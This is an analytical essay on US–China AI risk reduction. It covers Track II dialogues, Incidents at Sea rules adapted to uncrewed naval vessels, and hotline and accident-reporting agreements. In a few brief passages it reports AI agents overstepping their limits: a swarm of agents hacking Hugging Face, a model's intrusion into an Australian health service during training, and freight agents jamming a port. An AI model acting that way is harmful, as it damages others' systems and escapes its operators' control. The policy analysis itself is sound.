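The most recent Track 1.5 meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. The Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American organisation, brought together about 40 people, including Chinese officials and American business figures. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists AI as an area for cooperation, along with healthcare and food security, but does not mention a warning system.

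### Did the talks lead to the Lima statement?

Kahl came close to claiming some credit in January 2025, when he said that participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on the aim of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions and were proud to see Biden and Xi endorse the principle in Lima. His account shows that the participants agreed first, but not that their agreement led to the presidents' endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for the talks, went further at the same event and credited the glossary with the progress. That is unlikely, because the American list has no entry on nuclear launch decisions and Brookings published it only eleven weeks before the presidents met.

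In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in spring 2024, the dialogue's organisers reported a common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government first stated this at the Lima summit later that year, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Chinese experts had therefore accepted the principle at least six months before their government did so in public.

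The wording is also mild evidence that the dialogue influenced the presidents' statement. Both the Track II teams and the two presidents referred only to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was narrower than the Pentagon's 2022 promise. But American negotiators could have reached the same narrow wording without the Brookings dialogue if they had started with the broader version and met Chinese resistance.

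The idea was already US policy in 2022, when Kahl was still at the Pentagon. American officials therefore did not need the dialogue to think of it, and it may have passed from the government into the dialogue. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the official Geneva meeting of May 2024 with producing the Lima agreement, but its evidence is little more than the order of events.

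The dialogue probably made the statement easier for Beijing to accept, because Chinese specialists had already examined the principle and could tell officials what it would and would not require. There is no public evidence that the statement would have failed without the dialogue. A negotiator's memoir or a Chinese memo that drew on the talks could change that assessment.

### Did they lead to the incident channel?

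The evidence that these dialogues influenced the September 2026 channel is weaker. Chinese participants had asked for something like it. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Xiao Qian urged the two countries to strengthen communication channels for major AI incidents. The same week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning among the areas where they could cooperate.

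But the American proposal came through the Treasury, while the best-known American participants in the Brookings talks came from defence circles. Ruhl had published his hotline proposal in 2024, so officials could have found the idea without attending or reading about any dialogue. They also had a new reason to want a warning system after July 2026, when, as Lim and Kok recall, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The August Track 1.5 meeting took place less than four weeks before Bessent's announcement, but nothing in the published accounts connects the two.

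Participants do not seem to have claimed credit for the channel. Sun welcomed it as a new American proposal and said it would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and procedures for emergency communication. Kahl's list and the two glossaries contain early material that officials could use for these.

### Who is missing from the room

These talks draw a narrow group of people. IDAIS signatories are mostly scientists who already worry about advanced AI, although some companies signed the statement from the 2024 meeting in Beijing. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper by an American think tank, found fewer public warnings from the leaders of Chinese AI companies than from other prominent figures. The narrow attendance matters more for warnings than for definitions, since a good definition is useful whoever wrote it. The companies that run the agents hold the logs, and a procedure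 they have never seen may require facts they cannot supply in an hour. The October 2025 participants recognised part of this problem and recommended bringing in AI companies and telecommunications operators.

The lack of anyone who can speak authoritatively for the Chinese military is a more serious problem for incidents involving weapons. Schneider said in January 2025 that nobody in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could speak for either side's military, and that China had yet to publish policies on military AI comparable to the American ones. Sun sees a role for retired officers in Track II. They can explain how military officers think, but only serving commanders can say whether a duty officer would be allowed to admit that a drone was out of control.

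Having serving officers attend might not be enough to secure an agreement on reporting AI incidents. Serving officers took part in the older nuclear talks, yet Chinese experts resisted American calls for official dialogue and transparency, as Santoro (2022) recounts in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*. They argued that a country with a small arsenal needs secrecy to deter an attack. A Chinese general could make a similar argument against reporting AI failures, because an opponent might learn from each report where to strike.

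Participants see their inability to commit governments as partly an advantage. Xiao argued that scholars should study these risks while governments are not ready to discuss them directly. Schneider found that the teams could talk about AI and nuclear use through hypothetical cases, partly because nobody was making a promise. The same lack of authority makes Track II a poor substitute for an official channel during an outage, because a professor in Beijing might answer an American colleague's call but could not order a data centre to shut off the freight agents.

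## Rules of conduct for autonomous military systems, on the Incidents at Sea model

Serving officers, who are absent from most unofficial dialogues, negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other, and aircraft flew low over decks and rehearsed attacks. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. That May, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex*, killing the bomber's whole crew, as Pedrozo recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). The Soviet Union accepted the proposal in November 1970, and naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical discussion away from political attention.

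### What the 1972 agreement requires

The agreement governs how crews behave when they meet on the high seas, and does not limit how many ships or weapons either side may have. Ships must remain "well clear" of each other to avoid the risk of collision, and they must not hinder the manoeuvres of the other navy's formations. This matters most around an aircraft carrier, which usually has to hold a steady course into the wind while aircraft take off and land, so a destroyer that cuts across its bow can stop the flying.

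Crews may not simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship. They may not launch objects towards it or shine lights on its bridge. Pilots must approach ships and aircraft with caution, and may not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. A ship shadowing another must keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it. Crews in sight of each other use signals from the international collision regulations, the International Code of Signals or a list agreed between the two navies.

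The agreement also imposes duties before and after an encounter. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the navies must generally give three to five days' notice of any action that might endanger ships or aircraft. They exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, who are officers posted to their country's embassy in the other's capital, and meet every year to review how the agreement is working. A complaint about a reckless captain therefore goes to another naval officer, who knows what a close pass looks like from the bridge and has less reason than a foreign minister to defend it in public.

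The first review led to a 1973 protocol that banned simulated attacks on the other side's non-military ships. Later meetings kept to similar issues, and the U.S. Navy gives Russian interceptions of American aircraft as a typical subject. The Navy also records a meeting in Rhode Island in July 2017, three years after Russia's annexation of Crimea damaged most other contacts.

The agreement sets no minimum distances. A captain has to judge what "well clear" means from the speed and size of the ships, the weather and what the other crew seems to be doing. A fixed figure would have made breaches easier to prove, but it would also have allowed a hostile captain to stay just outside the limit all day. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* points out that crews can now measure distances with radar and GPS and record an infraction on video, which makes breaches easier to prove. The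 agreement also has no rules for encounters between submarines, which Smith attributes to American insistence.

### How much the agreement achieved

Pedrozo, a retired US Navy captain who taught law at the Naval War College, writes that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years. He took the figures from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and does not define an incident or say which navy counted them. Other accounts also describe a decline. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) describes a substantial drop over the first decade.

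A fall of that size is unlikely to be chance. If incidents happened independently at a steady average rate of 100 a year, nearly every year would have between 80 and 120. But American forces also left Vietnam in early 1973, during the agreement's first year, and the U.S. Naval Institute's article lists the Vietnam War among the causes of the earlier incidents, along with the Soviet naval build-up and the need to get close to a ship to watch it.

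Fewer encounters would produce fewer incidents even if captains behaved as before. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 encounters led to 100 incidents before the agreement and 500 led to 40 afterwards, incidents would have fallen by 60 per cent, but the risk per encounter would have fallen only from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. The agreement also came at a high point of détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, and the wish for calmer relations could have led both sides to sign it and to behave better.

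Individual episodes are more persuasive. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and no serious incident followed. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, a complaint under the agreement ended Soviet harassment of American ships, according to the Naval Historical Foundation.

The Incidents at Sea agreement also failed at times. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022), the United States alleged six Soviet violations in eight days in April 1980, when the USS *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea. This was less clearly a breach, because the Americans were claiming a right of passage through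 Soviet territorial waters and the agreement covers the high seas.

Other navies apparently found the arrangement useful. Britain signed its own version with Moscow in 1986, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries with such agreements, including the United States.

China and the United States have similar rules but a worse record. In 2014 they signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters, and both navies accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary agreement among Pacific navies. Dangerous encounters continued. A Chinese vice admiral, Xu Hongmeng, said at the time that the code would not affect conduct in the disputed East and South China Seas, according to gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts*.

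Pedrozo argues that the Soviet and American navies both wanted to sail freely across the world's oceans, while China and the United States disagree about what foreign militaries may do within 200 nautical miles of China's coast. A Chinese captain who drives off an American survey ship there may think he is enforcing the law. So the 1972 rules probably reduced incidents, but mainly where each navy already accepted the other's right to be there.

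### The proposals for uncrewed vehicles

In 2021 CNAS outlined an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems, mainly in the air and at sea. It drew on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and on prize law, the old European rules on which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime. Warships and privateers were out of contact with their governments for weeks, so governments had to decide in advance what captains were allowed to do. An autonomous vehicle is in a similar position once it loses contact with its operators.

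The CNAS paper's best argument is that governments can verify rules about what a drone does, even though they cannot read each other's code. One government can see whether another's drone obeys a rule such as "do not cross the bow of a ship that is launching aircraft." The paper also favors rules that a navy would hurt its own interests by breaking. Armies that refuse to take prisoners, for example, give their enemies a reason to fight to the death.

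CNAS suggested a "shoot-second" posture, in which an autonomous system fires only after being fired at. If every navy adopted this and every system worked as promised, no autonomous system would fire first. CNAS recognised that incentives could make such a rule fail. Before the First World War, prize law relied on warships being able to stop and search merchant vessels. Submarines that surfaced to do so exposed themselves to attack, which eventually led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

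The National Security Commission on AI, an official American advisory body that reported in 2021, also favoured confidence-building measures. But Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* cites the commission's report as an example of writing that stayed abstract.

Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, had given CNAS $100,000 to work out the details, and a German fund it advised had given the same amount. Part of the money paid for a workshop in Washington, where officials, officers and AI specialists tested a draft. Jacquelyn Schneider, who also wrote scenarios for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, ran a simulated crisis set in 2030. In the scenario, China was holding live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands, and American ships and aircraft had arrived to support the Philippines. Both sides had deployed many autonomous systems. Each group played the crisis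 with different measures already in force.

The draft also exposed a legal gap in the 2014 memorandum, whose definition of a military vessel, borrowed from other texts, seems to exclude vessels without crews. A Chinese or American lawyer could therefore argue that the existing rules neither protect nor restrain naval drones.

The finished report, CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), covers all uncrewed vehicles, whether software or a remote pilot is steering. An observer cannot tell the difference, and a piloted drone may switch to autonomous control when its link to the pilot fails.

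| | CNAS, 2021 | CNAS, 2024 | Questions at the Founders Pledge workshop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | Systems follow common "rules of the road" and fire only if fired upon. | Uncrewed aircraft minimise hazards to others. Neither side blinds uncrewed vehicles' sensors or control links, or puts nuclear weapons on them. | Is it enough for a naval drone to follow the collision regulations? |
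| Markings | Paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts show the degree of autonomy. | Markings and lights are suitable subjects for rules because others can see them. | Can a system show how autonomous it is? |
| Signals | Governments give notice of deployments in disputed areas and may add a hotline. | Vehicles use standard signals, working radio frequencies and an indication of lost control. | Should warnings go through military contacts or a dedicated line? |
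| Zones | Autonomous systems stay out of places such as demilitarised zones and airline routes. | Governments define possible exclusion zones for armed uncrewed vehicles. | Should both sides restrict autonomous systems in some areas? |

The 2024 report is more cautious than the 2021 paper about what rivals could believe. It says that others can check a vehicle's position, movement, lights and broadcasts, but mostly can't check its degree of autonomy or the conditions under which it would open fire. This weakens two of the earlier ideas, because a light that means "I am autonomous" could be false, and nobody can confirm a shoot-second rule until someone has fired. The 2024 list is a better basis for an agreement than the 2021 one.

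CNAS proposes that the United States first issue its own declaration, coordinated with allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. The United States would then negotiate a minimal set of measures with China through their existing maritime consultations, and a fuller set later. Either side could exempt its uncrewed vehicles from every measure except the nuclear rule, at any time and for as long as it needed.

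The exemption makes the package easier to sign, and an openly announced suspension would at least warn the other side. But governments would be most tempted to use the exemption in the kind of crisis the rules were meant for. CNAS accepts that either side might set the measures aside in such a crisis, because uncrewed vehicles offer a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A government can shoot down a drone to show resolve without killing anyone. CNAS expects the rules to help more in ordinary times, when they might stop a crisis from starting.

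### An uncrewed boat that loses its link

Suppose an American uncrewed patrol boat in the South China Sea loses its satellite link twelve nautical miles from a Chinese frigate. The frigate is barely moving, and the boat is heading straight for it at 24 knots. The frigate's captain has orders to fire on any unidentified craft that comes within two miles, and the boat will reach that distance in 25 minutes.

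A well-designed boat would stop or turn for home when it lost contact, but this one keeps going because its next waypoint lies beyond the frigate and its software does not recognise the ship as an obstacle.

The boat could still signal that something is wrong. Under the collision regulations, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require is "not under command" and shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day. A boat that has lost its operator but can still steer does not quite fit that description, and a captain who expected it to drift might mistake a sudden turn for an attack. The separate indication of lost control that CNAS recommended would be clearer, especially if the boat also broadcast its intended course, which the captain could check against his radar.

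An attacker could send the same signal, but it would still be useful because a navy that once used it to cover an attack could expect its rivals to fire on all its disabled boats afterwards. This is the kind of self-enforcing rule CNAS was looking for in 2021, though it would not restrain a government that had decided on war and needed to deceive its rivals only once.

The American operators know that the link has failed but not why. If a crewed American ship is nearby, its officers can call the frigate by radio. The Pacific code provides standard English phrases and coloured flares for such meetings, according to gCaptain. If no crewed ship is nearby, the message has to go through headquarters. The warning would reach the frigate with two minutes left if the operators take three minutes to rule out a brief dropout, American commanders take ten to approve the warning, and Chinese headquarters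 takes ten to pass it on.

The captain can learn something sooner by turning away. If the boat holds its course, it will pass behind him, which suggests a fault or a fixed route. If it turns to follow him, the evidence that it is attacking is much stronger, although a boat programmed to shadow ships might do the same. Turning away delays him a few minutes and may hurt his pride, if he believes that these are Chinese waters and the Americans should be the ones to move.

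His other obvious defence is to jam the boat. That might confuse an attacker, but it could also block the operators' attempts to regain control, and Chinese jamming might have broken the link to begin with. A 1989 Soviet-American agreement on dangerous military activities (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) forbids interference with command and control networks that could harm the other side's personnel or equipment. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, outlines the procedure. Forces that detect interference can tell the other side, which must stop it if it is responsible. The agreement does not bind China, but a version for uncrewed vehicles would let the operators ask the frigate's crew, without accusing them of anything, whether they are jamming and, if so, whether they will stop for five minutes.

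At two miles the captain fires a warning shot. If the boat is armed and follows a shoot-second rule, its software must classify the shot as an attack or a warning. If the boat fires back, the two navies will be exchanging fire even though both followed their rules, and with the link down nobody in America can call the boat off. A shoot-second rule therefore needs an exception for lost links, such as locking the weapons whenever contact fails. The US Navy might resist that, since an enemy could then disarm the boat by jamming the link.

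An unarmed boat would be less dangerous only if the captain believed it was unarmed. Ukraine has shown that a small uncrewed boat packed with explosives can sink a warship, so not seeing a gun would not reassure him much.

### Who answers for the vessel

Under the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), a warship must have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under regular naval discipline. The legal scholar Ronzitti notes that the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea restates this definition. An uncrewed boat does not fit it easily. Lawyers can argue that an officer ashore is in command and that the remote operators are the crew, but this argument is harder to maintain once the communications link to the boat has failed.

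The United States would still be responsible for the boat. Under the 1958 convention, each state must ensure safety at sea for ships under its flag, including their signals, communications and avoidance of collisions. Ships that a state owns or operates on government service are also immune from other states' jurisdiction. China could hold the United States responsible without first settling whether the boat was a warship.

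It is less obvious which person should answer. The officer who approved the mission may never have seen the software, the engineer who set the lost-link behaviour may work for a contractor, and the operator had no control at the time of the incident. CNAS adds that an observer often can't tell whether a navy or a company working for it is running an uncrewed vessel. The simplest remedy would be for each navy to name a responsible officer for every deployment, with a phone number the other side could call. That officer would need authority to order the vessel to stop and to admit that it had failed.

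### What survives when software is in command

Rules about visible conduct carry over best to autonomous systems. Software can be programmed not to cross a carrier's bow or point a weapon at a passing ship, and it may follow the rule more reliably than a pilot who is bored and wants to impress his squadron. Advance notice, the exchange through attachés and the annual review also carry over, because people would still run them. The attachés could have better evidence, since the vessel records where it went and which signals it received. Navies would probably share only part of that record, because a rival could learn from the rest how the software makes decisions.

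Rules that depend on seamanship need more work. The 1972 agreement set no minimum distance between ships, which was reasonable for experienced captains but leaves a gap when nobody aboard can exercise judgement. An engineer has to turn "well clear" into distances and speeds, and the Chinese and American figures may differ. A drone set to keep 500 yards away could alarm a crew that expects 2,000. Publishing the figures would prevent this misunderstanding, but a rival who knew them could use a fishing boat to push the drone off course. Rivals may also provoke drones just to watch the response, as CNAS notes in its 2024 report.

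Current AI models can interpret and explain an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". In 2021, CNAS argued that a human officer could follow such an order, but that even the most advanced AI could not understand broad guidance of that kind. A navy still has to know how a model would weigh defending the claims against avoiding war when a frigate is two miles away, and it has no good way to show a rival how the model would decide.

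Discipline is the part of the Incidents at Sea model that changes most for autonomous vessels. After 1972, a captain who behaved recklessly could expect a complaint to reach his superiors, and other captains could learn from what happened to him. Punishment has no effect on software, but a correction can reach every vessel that runs the same program. Those vessels also share the program's faults. If twenty boats misread the same unusual radar reflection at the same time and all turn towards Chinese ships, the malfunction will look far more like a coordinated attack than one captain's recklessness did.

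*New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) argues that a claim of malfunction is more credible if the government had already disclosed the weakness that caused it. A navy that had reported a radar fault in March would be easier to believe if it blamed that fault for an incident in June. But it would also have told its rival how to confuse its boats, so navies might disclose mainly the faults they have already fixed, which are the least useful for explaining a new incident. A government might also disclose a fault to prepare an excuse for a deliberate act.

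### Agents without a location

The naval model is much less useful for civilian AI agents. The freight agents that jammed the port in the earlier example have no physical position for other systems to keep clear of. One agent might run in data centres in three countries within an hour, so a boundary on a map would not restrict it. Port operators could instead ban agents from certain systems, but a foreign government could not check from a distance whether the agents stayed out.

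A ship also sails under one flag, so one government is responsible for it. An AI freight agent's model, server and owner may each fall under a different government, and each government could say in good faith that another is responsible.

Pedrozo raised a related objection to a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. Such an agreement would bind only navies and their aircraft, while most of the harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies. In March 2009 a group that included two cargo ships blocked the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, and tried to snag the equipment it was towing. Some of his other objections are outdated, such as the claim that China's navy was too weak for the United States to treat as an equal, but this one has become more important because private companies build and run most AI agents. Shoker and colleagues therefore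 want AI laboratories to take part when governments design such measures.

Most of the 1972 rules also deal with encounters in which one party comes too close to another or points something at it. The freight agents could each follow a perfect code of conduct and still overload the port, because the harm comes from their number and timing. The nearest naval equivalent is the rule that keeps formations from manoeuvring in traffic separation schemes, the marked lanes that ships use in crowded straits. Those lanes protect ships from congestion as well as from bad behaviour. A port could similarly limit how often agents may rebook, and it could start without an agreement with a rival government.

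## A leaders' hotline and a duty to report AI accidents

Ruhl's hotline is mainly meant to inform a foreign president who has to decide what a port jam means once it has happened. An AI incidents agreement would oblige each government to use the hotline. A port can slow its own traffic without asking anybody, but that does not help the president interpret a jam.

Ruhl expects prevention to fail sometimes, and cites the thousands of entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Governments therefore need a way to contain incidents as well as rules for avoiding them. He also wants measures that will not go out of date within months, and a hotline works the same way whichever company has the strongest model. Ruhl thought the two governments could agree on one without first settling their dispute over chips. He seems to have been right, because in September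 2026 the negotiators reportedly left chips out and agreed on a channel.

His two scenarios call for different promises. The United States owes the warning about its stray drone because the drone is American. In the other scenario, the AI belongs to a third country and China has done nothing wrong. If the agreement covered only each side's own systems, Beijing could keep quiet, and it might prefer to because a warning could reveal how its intelligence services had found out.

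Ruhl leaves open whether the governments should build a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they have. He lists two publicly known lines, a hotline between the capitals set up in 1998 and a telephone link between the militaries added in 2008. The military link would suit the stray drone, but it would suit the third country's AI less well because the general who answers has no authority over stock exchanges. A dedicated line could have staff who understand a message such as "the agents are retrying failed payments", but it might sit unused for years. An explicit agreement to use the existing lines would cost almost nothing, and duty officers would at least know which one to use.

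### Access to leaders: the 1963 link

The Cold War hotline was a pair of teleprinters, machines that print typed messages sent over a cable, rather than the red telephone most people picture. American and Soviet diplomats signed a short memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, in which each government promised to keep its own end working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and each side translated what it received. Writing was slower than talking, but it gave leaders a text to study with their advisers, and nobody had to rely on an interpreter hearing the words for the first time.

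The promise to deliver messages mattered more than the equipment. An ordinary diplomatic message passes through several officials, any of whom can decide that it can wait until morning. In the port case, delays by two such officials could use up the hour the defence minister had.

Direct access to leaders also has drawbacks. An official with weak evidence that a company's agents are misbehaving will hesitate to wake a president, and staff at the other end may take a message on the line as a sign that war is close. The 1963 memorandum did not reduce such hesitation because it did not say when either government had to send a message.

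### A duty to speak: the 1971 agreement

Eight years later, the two governments added a duty to report nuclear incidents. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the text and a short history of what Ruhl calls the Accidents Measures Agreement. American and Soviet negotiators at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks found early on that both sides worried about accidental war. They set up one working group on exchanging information about nuclear incidents and another on improving the hotline, and the governments signed the two resulting agreements in Washington on 30 September 1971.

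The table compares the main promises with versions an AI agreement might contain. Ruhl suggests the general model and the advance notices but does not go through the articles.

| Article | What each government promised in 1971 | A possible version for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | To notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must try at once to make it harmless. | Report a loss of control over an AI system that could start a conflict, and shut the system down. |
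| 3 | To notify the other immediately if missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something seems to be interfering with them, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. | Report unexplained interference with warning or command networks, whoever caused it. |
| 4 | To give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. | Give notice of tests and deployments that the other side could mistake for an attack. |
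| 5 | To act, in other unexplained nuclear incidents, in ways that are hard to misinterpret. Either side may offer information or ask for it. | Ask whether the other side knows anything about an outage, without accusing it. |
| 6 | To send urgent messages mainly over the hotline, and others by any suitable route. | Keep the leaders' line for emergencies and send the rest through an office. |

Article 3 is the most useful model for Ruhl's case of the third country's AI because it requires a government that sees something strange to report it, even if that government did not cause it and does not know what it is.

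The agreement used a single test instead of a list of accident types. Each government had to judge for itself whether an incident could create a risk of nuclear war. That kept trivial mishaps off the hotline, but it also allowed governments to stay silent. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into American warning computers, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. American fighters took off before officers established that the alarm was false. Leonid Brezhnev complained to Jimmy Carter in a secret message a few days later. An American lawyer could have answered that Article 3 did not apply, because the warning system had not detected any object.

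Still, a duty to report gives an embarrassed official a reason to disclose an accident. Without one, somebody in Washington has to make the case for admitting a failure to Beijing, and others will oppose it while time runs out. The duty shifts the burden to the official who wants to stay silent, who has to explain why the government should break its word.

A duty to report also makes silence more suspicious. Suppose a government traces 100 strange events to its rival, of which 90 are accidents and 10 are attacks, and the rival sends no message about the attacks. If the rival has no duty and explains only one accident in five, 82 events remain unexplained, and about 12 per cent of those are attacks. If it has a duty and explains four accidents in five, only 28 events remain unexplained, but about 36 per cent of those are attacks. With the duty, 54 more accidents are explained, but the 18 that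 go unreported become more dangerous because the government that hears nothing has more reason to suspect an attack. A duty to report is therefore safest when the governments that accept it can find out about their own accidents in time to report them.

### Routine traffic: the centres of 1987

In September 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The American one is in the State Department, which could also host an AI channel. Al-Sayed's article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026), says the American and Russian centres now maintain a secure link, open around the clock, for sending short formatted messages about arms control agreements.

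At first the centres mainly handled advance notices of missile launches, while accident warnings stayed on the hotline. A launch notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the payload will come down. For test flights, the START I treaty of 1991 added details such as the radio frequencies on which the missile would broadcast its flight data. The notice is a form, so a duty officer can fill it in without worrying about tone, and the officer who receives it can understand it without knowing much of the other language.

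Later treaties produced frequent messages. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in about twelve years, or nearly six a day. Staff who handle that many messages soon notice if the link breaks, and they know what an ordinary message looks like. Hotline operators had to rely on regular test messages, and the Americans sometimes sent passages of literature as tests.

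But this traffic depends on treaties. Russia stopped sending most New START notices in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The traffic is therefore presumably far lighter than it used to be.

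An AI channel between Washington and Beijing would at first have no treaty messages to carry. Ruhl suggests notices of large training runs and new AI-enabled military systems, which would give the channel's staff something to send. A notice that the US Navy is about to deploy a new kind of autonomous boat would work much like a launch notice, since Chinese forces will see the boat and may wonder what it is doing.

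The case for announcing training runs is weaker. On radar, a missile launch looks like an attack, but a training run just makes a building use a lot of electricity, so announcing one would prevent few false alarms. It would also show a rival how fast the country's companies were moving. An announcement could still help in a case like the OpenAI model's intrusion into the Australian health service, which happened during a training exercise. Foreign officials might trace such an intrusion sooner if they knew that a large run was under way and whom to ask about it.

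Ruhl modelled this idea on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, would need about 29 days to reach that threshold, so the US would have had time to tell China before the run ended. But Trump revoked the order in January 2025. To send such notices now, the US government would need a new rule or voluntary reports from companies.

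### When the government does not own the system

The governments that signed the 1971 agreement owned the weapons it covered, and their armed forces kept lists of the warheads and guarded them. An officer who lost one had every reason to tell a superior, and the news would soon reach the government, which had to notify the other.

Private companies run most AI systems, and Al-Sayed considers this the main limit of the nuclear model. In arms control, she points out, the same body took the action, understood it and reported it. The US government only encourages AI companies to give it access to their models and has little independent capacity to test or monitor them. Some recent hacks by AI models became known only because the companies reported themselves.

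The Australian case shows how long this can take. The intrusion happened in June, and the news broke on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026). The gap was at least twelve weeks. American officials may have known before the public did, but a duty to report "immediately", as in 1971, would mean little if it began when the government found out and the company could take three months to tell it. If the duty began when the company found out, Washington could break its promise to Beijing without knowing that anything had happened.

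The duty to make the weapon harmless is even harder to apply to AI. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, though this might also stop thousands of customers' legitimate work. Nobody can switch off every copy of a model that people have downloaded, such as China's Kimi. If someone in Brazil adapted Kimi and lost control of it, Beijing could share what its engineers knew about the model but could not make it harmless, as Article 2 required of a bomb's owner.

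Nuclear accidents were also rare enough for leaders to hear about each serious one. If a duty to report AI accidents produced even 1,000 messages a year, that would be nearly three a day, too many for a president to read. Article 6 offers a sensible solution, with the hotline for urgent messages and an office like the 1987 centres for everything else. Someone would still have to decide quickly which messages were urgent, often from a company's incomplete first account.

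Al-Sayed concludes that copying the risk reduction centres would be pointless unless governments also regulated AI companies and held them accountable. She also worries that messages between governments would draw attention away from the developers whose failures caused the incidents. Her conclusion goes a little too far. The channel could handle military accidents without any new law on companies, because armed forces know a good deal about their own drones. Washington might also first learn from a question from Beijing that an American company's agents had gone wrong, and an official could then call the company. But she is right about a duty to report civilian accidents, because without one a government cannot count on learning about them in time to notify others.

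IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) describes a six-point plan released in October by Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles commerce and technology. The plan would set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, with independent audits and reporting of serious failures, and create a secure channel to Beijing modelled on the Washington–Moscow hotline. It runs against the Trump administration's preference for light regulation, but its reporting requirement would give American officials information about failures to share over the hotline.

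### The nuclear comparison since September 2026

People were comparing AI incidents with nuclear ones before the two governments had agreed on anything. A week before Xi's visit, Baptista and Chen (2026) reported in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* that leaders might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with a nuclear command network was an attack. The experts' proposals included human control over serious cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. In *Washington e Pechino vogliono evitare sorprese sull'ia*, the French commentator Pierre Haski (2026) also recalled how the superpowers had managed their arsenals, but cautioned that the negotiators had so far agreed only to discuss the subject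 at the summit.

After the governments announced the channel, the headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) called it "nuclear-hotline-style". That description overstates the channel's public terms. The published texts contain no duty to notify and do not repeat the 1963 promise to deliver messages to the head of government, so they commit Washington and Beijing to less than the first hotline agreement required.

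In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) thinks it is more useful to judge the channel as a confidence-building measure than as arms control, because it has no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development. Ruhl's incidents agreement would go further than the voluntary steps Lonergan describes, because it would be binding. The 1971 agreement was also binding and had no end date, but it provided no inspectors or penalties. A government that hid an accident mainly risked its rival finding out and no longer believing it.

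The 1971 agreement also had a rough version of the shared criteria and agreed responses that Christopher LaRoche called for in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, with a test for when to report and an instruction to make the weapon harmless. Two working groups had spent months on the details. So LaRoche's objection applies more to the bare channel of September 2026 than to Ruhl's full proposal, although Ruhl does not say which AI incidents would have to be reported either.

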